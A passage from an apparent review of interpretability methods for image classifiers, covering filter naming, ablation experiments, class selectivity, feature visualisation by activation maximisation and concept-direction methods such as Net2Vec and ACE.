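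The best method averaged a correlation of 0.19, and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. At 0.19, the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activity. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the raters made mistakes on about 13% of the images. Still, a name that clearly fits the images that activate a filter most strongly may be a poor guide to how the filter responds to other images.

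Network Dissection did too poorly in an automatic pre-test to be included in the human study, scoring 0.12 on the ResNet-50 and 0.03 on the transformer, which it was not designed for. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to the Broden dataset, which lacks the animal species that an ImageNet network must distinguish. More surprisingly, methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because these methods also look only at the strongest responses, and so produce names that are too specific.

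Several 2026 papers try to broaden the evidence about what a filter detects. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds images that resemble those that most activate a neuron but don't activate it themselves. Such images could rule out "animal" as the name for the pet filter. *What is Missing?* (2026) deals with neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. Overlap can't identify these neurons because an absent concept occupies no part of the image. *LINE* (2026) has a language model propose a name and revise it over several rounds. It can still capture only one meaning of a polysemantic filter (one that responds to several unrelated patterns), and it works less well in specialised fields such as medical imaging, where the models may lack the relevant concepts.

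### Filters that radiologists named

In a specialised field, experts can name what filters detect. Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, trained four networks to detect cancer in patches of breast X-rays. They used Network Dissection to highlight the regions that activated each filter, and had two breast radiologists and a medical physicist name what the regions showed. In an online survey, the experts looked at 40 to 50 filters from a network, said whether each showed a recognisable phenomenon, and described how that phenomenon was connected with cancer.

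Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 filters with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms, and many matched. The experts named masses with spiculated (spiky) edges, calcifications, distorted tissue and dense breast tissue, although the training labels recorded only whether a patch contained cancer. One filter responded to the chest muscle, which has no entry of its own in BI-RADS. Others responded to a mix of masses and calcifications, or had no clear connection with cancer.

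The survey shows that experts can recognise what they see in many of these highlights. It doesn't show how common such filters are, because Wu and colleagues chose some of them for responding most strongly to mostly cancerous patches, and they don't report what share of the 134 matched. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. Wu and colleagues write that the networks use breast density to make predictions, but they didn't switch off a density filter to see whether any prediction changed.

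### Removing filters one at a time

A network does not need nameable filters to be accurate. Bau and colleagues showed this in 2017 by applying a random rotation to the 256 activation maps of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new map was a weighted combination of all the old ones. If the next layer undoes the mixing, the network's answers stay the same. But the number of different concepts that matched a map fell by 80%. When Zhou and colleagues later retrained the layers above, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the mixed maps and 51.9% with the original ones.

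This also rules out the idea that any map would match something on a list of 1,197 concepts. The original filters are special in that people can name them. That doesn't show whether a particular trained network relies on them, which researchers usually test by ablation, setting a filter's output to zero and measuring what the network gets wrong.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether filters that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured this with a class selectivity index:

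```
selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes)
              / (highest class average + average over other classes)
```

A filter whose average activation is 6 for school buses and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A filter that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

Researchers removed units one by one from three networks and compared each unit's selectivity with the increase in the network's error on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to do less harm. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet,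 selective filters again mattered no more than others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A wheel filter responds to cars, lorries and bicycles, so its class selectivity is modest even if it detects wheels reliably. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether networks need wheel filters.

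Removing a filter, like hiding a superpixel, requires a replacement value. Morcos and colleagues tried setting activation maps to their average instead of zero and found, perhaps unexpectedly, that the average did more damage. They used zero for all their other experiments.

### Overall accuracy hides the damage to single classes

The same year, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

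The same arithmetic explains both results. If every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in the 365 classes. Removing one filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points, which contributes only 0.14 points to the drop in overall accuracy. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would dismiss a change that small, and small gains in unrelated classes can cancel it.

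For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the finding of Morcos and colleagues that removing more selective filters tends to reduce overall accuracy less. But the more selective a filter was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the class it affected most. A good match with a Broden concept also predicted damage to a single class, though less strongly, probably because a concept such as "bed" is useful for recognizing several kinds of scene.

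The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show a fairly large drop in accuracy, since removing almost anything changes some borderline predictions. Two findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Removing random combinations of filters hurt the worst-hit class less than removing single filters did. The worst-hit classes also make sense given what the filter detects. Removing the waterfall filter did the most harm to waterfalls, followed by fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also predicted the worst-hit class from a filter's match with Broden concepts, and were right for 39% of the filters in two networks that they had not used to fit the prediction.

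Training also affects how much a class depends on one filter. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with dropout, randomly switching off half of the last layer's filters, removing any one filter later did much less damage, and far fewer filters matched a concept. The resulting network was 2% less accurate, so a network can spread the same information over many filters with a small loss of accuracy.

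### Twenty filters for a ski resort

If several filters together support a class, removing them all should destroy the network's ability to recognize it. Bau and colleagues tested this in VGG-16 in 2020. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then removed groups of filters, without retraining, and measured accuracy on new images.

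For ski resorts, the four most important filters matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table's ski-resort column shows the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50%. The last column shows its accuracy over all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Filters removed | Ski resort | All classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
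| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 filters left the network almost unable to recognise ski resorts but barely affected anything else. When only those 20 were kept, it could still recognise ski resorts fairly well but almost nothing else. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's top 20 filters lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

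Filters among the four most important for many classes tended to match concepts better than filters important to one class or none. A plausible reason is that snow and trees are useful for many scenes, and people also have words for them. This result is the strongest evidence in this group of experiments that networks use filters people can name.

However, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 filters by how much removing them hurt recognition, not by their labels. The experiment shows that ski-resort recognition depends on a particular filter, but the label "snow" still comes from the overlap test. A filter that responds to any large, bright, smooth surface would overlap with snow in the same photographs, and removing it would hurt ski-resort recognition just as much. Distinguishing a snow filter from a bright-surface filter would require showing the network sand dunes or white tablecloths and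 checking whether the filter responds and whether the ski-resort score rises with it.

### Training a network to do without selective filters

Ablation shows what happens to a network that learned to work with a filter and then loses it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether networks need to learn selective filters in the first place. They added the average selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

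```
loss = classification error − α × average selectivity
```

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

A ResNet-18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Penalizing selectivity with α = −1 lowered it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as under normal training. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every setting tested, to roughly 25% at α = 5. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost only about 2% of accuracy when its selectivity was a twentieth of normal.

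A network might lower its index by moving selectivity into combinations of filters, which the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination with the highest selectivity, and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew. The networks had therefore learned something different rather than rearranging the same information across filters.

Leavitt and Morcos show that a network can learn to classify images without highly class-selective filters. This is compatible with the ski-resort experiment, in which Bau and colleagues show that an ordinary VGG-16 largely depends on a few such filters to recognise ski resorts. A network that has learned to rely on selective filters may still need them, even if another network could learn the same task without them. Selective filters may also matter in the first rounds of training, when *On the special role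 of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that they are important for learning. Removing them from a finished network can't reveal this.

### Why a harmless removal proves little

If a network has three duplicate snow filters and needs only one, removing any one of them changes nothing. Ablating them one at a time therefore gives all three an importance of zero, even though the network relies completely on snow. The same problem arises with the bicycle network, which needs only one of the two wheels.

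Networks seem to contain many near-duplicate neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) assigned the label "dog" to more than 146 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50. These neurons probably respond to different breeds, parts and poses, but they likely overlap a good deal. Redundancy may also explain part of the disagreement about selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that one group found no benefit from selective units when it removed them one at a time, but a mild benefit when it removed several together.

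Removing filters in groups helps only if the groups are well chosen. Bau and colleagues ranked filters by the damage done when each was removed alone, so three interchangeable snow filters would have ranked near the bottom. This can't have mattered much in the ski-resort case, because the 492 filters left after removing the top 20 were nearly useless for that class. Zhou and colleagues instead removed filters one at a time, each time choosing the filter whose removal did the most harm given those already removed. Removing ten filters this way lowered accuracy on the target class by more than 40 percentage points on average, while removing random filters did almost nothing. But this search can also miss a pair of duplicate filters, because removing one does no apparent harm while the other remains.

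Recent work mostly responds by changing what it removes. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) samples many combinations of removed units, much as LIME samples occlusion patterns, and favours those that leave the network able to do the task. It weights each combination by the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), so one with 95% accuracy counts 19 times as much as one with 50%. A unit is important if nearly all the successful combinations keep it, or nearly all remove it. Like LIME, the method can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations, because a layer with 512 filters has about 10¹⁵⁴ of them.

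*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of a language model, found that removing a single readable unit hardly changed the model's predictions, and attributed this to training spreading each feature over many units. It recommends removing a feature from all of them at once by subtracting the weighted combination of units that carries it. For image networks, that would mean testing weighted combinations of filters instead of single filters.

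Removing groups of single units still gives useful results when the effect is large. In an audio network, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) switched off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz, which affected the network's classifications more than switching off random neurons did. Accuracy on country and pop went up, apparently because the same neurons had led the network to mistake some country and pop songs for other genres. Looking only at what the neurons respond to would not have revealed this error.

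## Synthetic images of what a filter prefers

Photographs make it hard to tell what a filter detects because they contain many things at once. If a filter responds most strongly to photographs of dogs on lawns, it may be responding to the fur, the grass or both. Activation maximisation, the method behind feature visualisations, instead starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step until the filter responds strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that this separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause, so grass should appear in the image only if it makes the filter respond.

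### Climbing the gradient

The method repeats one update, which *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives in this form:

```
new image = image + η × (gradient of the filter's response)
```

The step size η sets how much the pixel values change at each step. Unlike training, which adjusts a network's weights to suit the images, activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

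Suppose the 3×3 edge filter described earlier, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, covers a grey patch of brightness 0.5, and η is 0.1. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so each step darkens the left column by 0.1 and brightens the right column by 0.1. The response rises from 0 to 0.6 after one step and to 3 after five, when the pixels in those columns reach their limits of 0 and 1. The patch now shows the dark-to-bright edge that the filter detects. The middle column never changes because its weights are zero, so it would still be noise if the patch had started as noise.

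For a deeper filter, the gradient changes as the image changes. Gradient ascent may also end at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves but that isn't the best one possible. Researchers can maximise the response at one position, over a whole activation map, or for a whole class. Olah and colleagues got better pictures of classes by maximising a class's score rather than its probability, possibly because the probability also rises when the image contains evidence against the other classes.

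### Why the raw result looks like noise

Without further constraints, the method produces fine-grained patterns that strongly activate a deep filter but mean nothing to a person. One reason is that a single number after AlexNet's last pooling step can depend on up to 114,075 colour values (195 × 195 × 3), so slight changes to each value in the right direction can add up to a large response. The procedure does not require these changes to form a shape.

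The way filters move across the image also contributes. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, covering pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 4 and 6 only once. The gradient therefore tends to alternate between stronger and weaker from pixel to pixel, which produces a checkerboard in two dimensions. Pooling has a similar effect.

Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation but say that nobody fully understands the patterns. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network give the wrong answer. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the filter detects usually appears too, but the noise dominates.

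### Penalties, shifts and waves

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unnatural-looking images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general objective as

```
best image = the x that maximises  L(x) − λ R(x)
```

where L is the response, R is the penalty and λ sets how much the penalty counts. A common penalty is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the made-up example below, R is the sum of the squared differences along a row of six pixels.

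| Row of pixels | Response | Penalty | Total, λ = 0.5 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | −40 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | −3 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2 |

The filter is the same in every column, but the preferred image is a set of stripes at λ = 0.5, a sharp edge at λ = 1 and a smooth ramp at λ = 10. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress real edges along with the noise.

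Another constraint is to shift, rotate or resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. Moving the striped row by one pixel swaps its dark and bright pixels, which would ruin the response of a filter tuned to the original stripes, but a broad edge moved by one pixel still mostly matches. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues moved their images by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and then moved them again by up to 8 pixels. Researchers often combine these methods. *SALVE* (2025), for example, uses random transformations, total variation and a penalty on large pixel values.

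Olah and colleagues also used the gradient to adjust waves instead of pixels. Any picture can be written as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to very fine stripes. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its bright bands fall. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural photographs. Olah and colleagues scaled the waves so that broad patterns develop more easily, though fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps strengthening them. They couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the optimization or also changes the final image.

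### MACO fixes the magnitudes

Scaling the waves is not enough for some newer networks. Fel and colleagues used this scaling to make pictures for every ImageNet class from a vision transformer, and found that the fine waves were much stronger than in photographs. They had not seen this with older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, prevents it by fixing every wave's magnitude at its average over a set of natural images, such as ImageNet:

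```
image = inverse Fourier transform of  r × e^(iφ)
```

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases. The method optimises only the phases, which halves the number of values to find and removes the need to choose λ. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. They still add random noise and use random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average.

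The MACO paper compares its method with that of Olah and colleagues, using pictures of ImageNet classes made from three networks and shown to six others. Depending on the pair of networks, the second network recognised 48% to 97% of MACO's pictures and 20% to 64% of the older method's. MACO did better in all 18 pairs.

But the more natural pictures activated the network less. For one transformer, the class score was about 5 with the crops and noise and 11.7 without them. Fel and colleagues conclude that plausible images do not necessarily maximise the score.

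### Do the constraints remove real evidence?

The score may be lower because the constraints removed patterns that activate the network but never occur in photographs, or because they removed cues that the network uses.

The imagined ferry network, which relies on a faint sensor pattern, is an example of the second case. Unconstrained activation maximisation would draw the pattern at full strength, and the image would look like static but correctly show what the network uses. A smoothing penalty would erase the pattern. Random shifts would also erase it, because it has a fixed position in the frame. There is also evidence that real networks use some patterns too faint for people to notice.

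Explainable Intelligent Systems' essay *Feature Visualization* objects to how researchers choose the constraints. They try a setting, look at the pictures and keep the change if the pictures are easier to understand. The essay compares this to exploratory data analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Because the pictures are selected for being easy to understand, they are poor evidence that the network itself is easy to understand.

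Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a related point mathematically. The image that maximises L − λR is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

```
exp(L(x)) × exp(−λ R(x))
```

The second factor is a prior, an assumption about which images are likely, and it doesn't depend on the network. A visualisation may therefore be smooth because of the filter, the penalty or both.

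Fel and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that a visualisation may have to depart from the wave magnitudes of natural images to show what a network has learned, including any misleading cues.

### Comparing how a network processes photographs and visualisations

If a visualisation explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on Inception-V1, an unaltered ImageNet network. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to visualise units in the last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each.

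At every layer, they recorded the activations and calculated Spearman correlations between pairs of images. The upper reference line is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and the lower line is the average for photographs of different classes. They then rescaled the results so that the upper line is 1 and the lower line is 0:

```
            (photograph vs visualisation) − (different classes)
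similarity = ---------------------------------------------------
                  (same class) − (different classes)
```

If two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.10, and a cat photograph and a cat visualisation at 0.12, the similarity is (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1.

The similarity was close to zero for roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the first two-thirds, the activations for a cat visualisation differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph did. The low similarity continued into layers that Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. Differences in only the earliest layers would matter little, since a drawing of a cat can also have different edges and colours from a photograph.

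Any unusual picture might produce this result, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. One, NINCO, contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still produced far more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not fully explain the gap.

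Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. This is strong evidence against one method on one network, but they did not test filters in the middle layers this way, so it is less clear what the result means for those filters. Some of the gap may also come from layout, because the correlations compare activations position by position, and visualisations often repeat a motif across the frame while a photograph usually shows an object once.

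Passing the test would not prove that a visualisation is right either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

They also show that someone able to alter a network can change its visualisations while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs.

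### What a maximum can guarantee

Even a perfect visualisation shows only where a filter's response is highest, so a better optimiser would not remove every problem. Geirhos and colleagues worked out what a user can infer from this kind of information. They assume that the user knows the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with both values, and must predict the response to any other image.

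Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem is that no prediction method can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the response comes from a trained neural network. This is because every filter shares its visualisation with another filter, and any prediction method will be wrong by at least half the range on some image for one of the two.

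Two filters adapted from their proof show why. Both respond only to the brightness of one patch, and their responses rise from 0 for black to 1 for white. Their visualisations are therefore identical, with a white patch for the maximum and a black one for the minimum. But a grey patch at half brightness produces a response of 0.02 in filter A and 0.98 in filter B.

A second theorem shows that the user can't even be sure whether a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These results depend on what else the user knows about the filter.

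| What the user knows about the response | Can the user reliably predict it? | Can the user tell high from low? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it comes from a trained network | No | No |
| It is piecewise linear, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

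Even for a linear filter, the image that produces the highest response may not show which inputs have the larger weights. Suppose a filter has two inputs, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Pixel values can't exceed 1, so the response is highest when both pixels are white. Swapping the weights gives the same image.

Geirhos and colleagues note that a constraint can help here. If the objective subtracts half the sum of the squared pixel values, the best image has pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.1, the same values as the filter's weights. So a penalty doesn't always make a visualisation less faithful. This one works because the filter is linear, and nobody knows of a penalty that does the same for a deep network.

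The theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that visualisations of trained filters usually mislead. People can sometimes predict a filter's response from these images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. How often training produces them is an open question. The argument extends to the photographs that activate a filter most strongly.

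### Using visualisations with other evidence

Olah and colleagues wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they checked their interpretations against photographs.

In one of their examples, a single visualisation of a unit contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then made several visualisations at once, with an extra term in the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. Checking the photographs was necessary because the extra term can introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

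The same method revealed a polysemantic unit that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single visualisation could easily have shown only one of these.

Photographs still don't show what the rest of the network does with a unit's response. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that the team's 2017 work left this out, and combines visualisations with other techniques to show it. Another way to show it is to read the weights between filters. If a picture suggests that a filter detects wheels, positive weights from filters for curves and spokes would support that. The support is weaker if the curve and spoke filters were also identified only from visualisations, because the same method could have misled the researcher each time.

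This defence answers the charge that Olah and colleagues relied on pictures alone. The processing-path test still casts doubt on their stronger claim that optimisation isolates the causes of a network's behaviour. The two sides are fairly close on practical use, since Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using visualisations alongside real examples to explore a network, though not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

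### Newer ways to make the pictures natural

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) optimise an image until its activations in several layers are distributed similarly to those of real reference photographs, instead of maximising the response. They use photographs of a class as references when visualising that class, and the image patches that activate a filter most when visualising a filter inside the network.

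To compare two activation maps, VITAL sorts the values in each and measures the differences between values of the same rank. Suppose a pattern appears once in a photograph, giving a map with the values 0, 0, 1 and 8. A visualisation that repeats the pattern everywhere might have 6, 7, 7 and 8. The highest values match, but the mean squared difference is (36 + 49 + 36 + 0)/4 = 30.25, so the optimiser removes the repeats. For filters inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target, which reduces the influence of background that appears alongside the target, such as the grass behind an animal's ear.

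Görgün and colleagues tested whether the network being explained and CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text, assigned each visualisation to the intended class.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | CLIP, on ResNet-50's pictures | ViT-L-32 | CLIP, on ViT-L-32's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
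| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | not applicable | 69.1% | not applicable | 65.8% |

The first two methods scored surprisingly low, given that both had maximised the score of the intended class. MACO also did far worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other networks recognised at least 82% of the pictures it made from a similar ResNet. The settings probably explain much of this difference.

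VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but they may not be faithful to the network. VITAL copies the activation statistics of real pineapple photographs, so its pineapple picture may contain whatever those photographs have in common, whether or not the network relies on it. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but they themselves come from an explanation method. VITAL would also have an advantage in the processing-path test because it directly optimises the activation similarity that the test measures.

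Other recent methods rely on an image generator to make the pictures realistic. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion generates a picture from it that activates the chosen units. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, change the internal code from which a generator makes a picture, which avoids a separate optimisation for each image. They apply this to brain scans as well as artificial networks. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) instead uses activation maximisation to study features inside image generators.

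When a generator makes the picture, it is hard to tell which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Fel and colleagues avoided generators for this reason. Prompts are also limiting because a filter may respond to a pattern that no short description captures.

EnergyDPS, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses a diffusion model without a prompt. A diffusion model removes noise from an image in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished picture and nudges it in the direction that increases the response. The aim is to sample pictures in proportion to

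```
(how likely the picture is as a natural image) × exp(β × response)
```

where β sets the strength of the nudge. This makes the prior explicit, whereas a smoothing penalty hides it. It also gives a range of pictures instead of a single extreme one.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, where each feature is a learned combination of units. They adjusted both methods to produce similar average responses (16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO). EnergyDPS scored 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality, and MACO scored 0.42. This comparison is fairer than most because neither method could produce better pictures by activating the feature much less. But the score measures only how the pictures look. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for natural images can hide unnatural evidence that a model uses. A generator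 that produces only clean photographs could not, for instance, draw the ferry network's sensor pattern.

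## Combinations of filters as units of explanation

A polysemantic filter responds to several different patterns. Olah and colleagues visualised one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. No single name fits this filter, so better pictures of it don't help much, and removing it could disturb the network's detection of all three. A concept direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's filters, may separate patterns that one filter mixes.

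### Three patterns in two filters

The superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation for polysemantic filters, holds that a layer stores more patterns than it has filters, so some filters must take part in several. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two neurons that store horses, cars and cats along three directions. The activations below are made up.

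| Picture | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | 0.8 × filter 1 + 0.6 × filter 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Horse | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Weaker car and horse together | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Filter 1 alone looks like a detector of cars and cats. The weighted sum in the last column is higher for the cat than for the car or the horse, so a later layer could use it to pick out cats. But a car and a horse together, shown in the last row, give the same activations as a cat. Storing three patterns in two filters therefore works only if cars and horses rarely appear together.

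Klindt and colleagues looked for such directions in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used K-means, which sorts lists of activations into a chosen number of clusters, and took a direction from each cluster. The five images that most activated a direction looked more alike, on an automatic measure, than the five that most activated a single neuron. This fits the superposition hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because K-means groups images with similar activations and would tend to find images that look alike even without superposition. Not every combination is better than a single filter. When Bau and colleagues mixed AlexNet's filters at random, the mixtures matched far fewer concepts than the original filters did.

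### Net2Vec and concepts spread over several filters

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) provided early evidence that concepts are spread over several filters. They ran the Broden images through AlexNet and thresholded each activation map much as Network Dissection does. For each concept, such as "dog", they learned one weight per filter. At each position, they added up the weights of the filters above their thresholds and marked the position as "dog" if the total was positive.

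The weights were fitted on some images and tested on others. In the last convolutional layer, the combination outlined 75.7% of concepts at least as well as the best single filter did. When the task was only to detect whether the concept was in the picture, the combination did at least as well for 88.1% of concepts. Most of the concepts on which it did worse had very few training images or covered less than 1% of the picture.

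A concept usually needed only some of the layer's 256 filters. Outlining worked best with about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Filters also served several concepts, which were sometimes related. One responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so "animal torso" may describe it better than any of the three labels.

Combinations usually do better than single filters, which is not surprising because a single filter is a combination in which every other weight is zero. The learned weights show that a later layer could recover "dog" from several filters, but not that AlexNet does this when it classifies a dog.

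### One formula for three methods

Net2Vec needs people to label the concepts first. ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders look for concept directions without labels, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write all three as versions of the same approximation:

```
A ≈ Z Dᵀ
```

A holds the activations, with one row for each piece of an image and one column for each filter. D is the dictionary. Each of its columns is a concept direction, with one weight per filter. Z holds the codes, which say how much of each concept a piece contains. The raised T means that D is turned on its side so that the multiplication works. Here is a made-up example with three pieces, three filters and two concepts:

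```
        A                Z             Dᵀ
  2    1    0         1     0       2   1   0
  0    1    3    =    0     1       0   1   3
  1   1.5   3        0.5    1
```

If the concepts are a chainsaw's blade and engine, the first piece shows only the blade, the second shows only the engine, and the third shows the engine and half as much blade as the first. The three methods place different constraints on Z and D. ACE puts each piece in exactly one cluster, CRAFT allows no negative numbers, and a sparse autoencoder allows only a few non-zero codes in each row.

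### ACE turns superpixels into concepts

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) combines the two kinds of unit by grouping superpixels according to the network's activations. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in four steps:

1. Take 50 images of a class and cut each one into 15, 50 and 80 SLIC superpixels, to catch whole objects, parts and textures.
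2. Enlarge each superpixel to the network's input size, fill the space around it with a fixed value, and record the activations in a late layer of Inception-V3.
3. Cluster the activations with K-means and discard pieces far from the centre of their cluster. Each remaining cluster is a concept.
4. Score each concept with TCAV, which nudges the activations of the class images towards those of the concept's examples. The score is the share of images whose class score would rise.

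People found the clusters coherent. Thirty participants looked for the odd one out among six image pieces and were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts. In another test, 30 participants compared four pieces of one concept with four random pieces from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. When they described the concept in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym. These results show that people can interpret the concepts, but not whether the network uses them, since pieces of asphalt would look alike even if the network didn't use asphalt to recognise police vans.

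To test whether the concepts affected the network's predictions, Ghorbani and colleagues removed them from 1,000 new images, starting with those that had the highest TCAV scores. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48, so relying on jerseys is a plausible shortcut.

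They also pasted pieces of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network named the right class in more than 80% of these pictures. For example, it labelled pieces of zebra skin "zebra" without the animal's shape. The network can therefore recognise some classes without the normal arrangement of parts, but these pictures are very unusual, and it may rely more on shape when a whole animal is present.

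The same problem affects ACE's clusters. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) point out in *CRAFT* that the filling around each superpixel can bias the explanation. Two superpixels may end up in one cluster because their outlines against the filling look alike. *CRAFT* also objects that each superpixel can belong to only one cluster, so one that contains both fur and grass has to count as either fur or grass.

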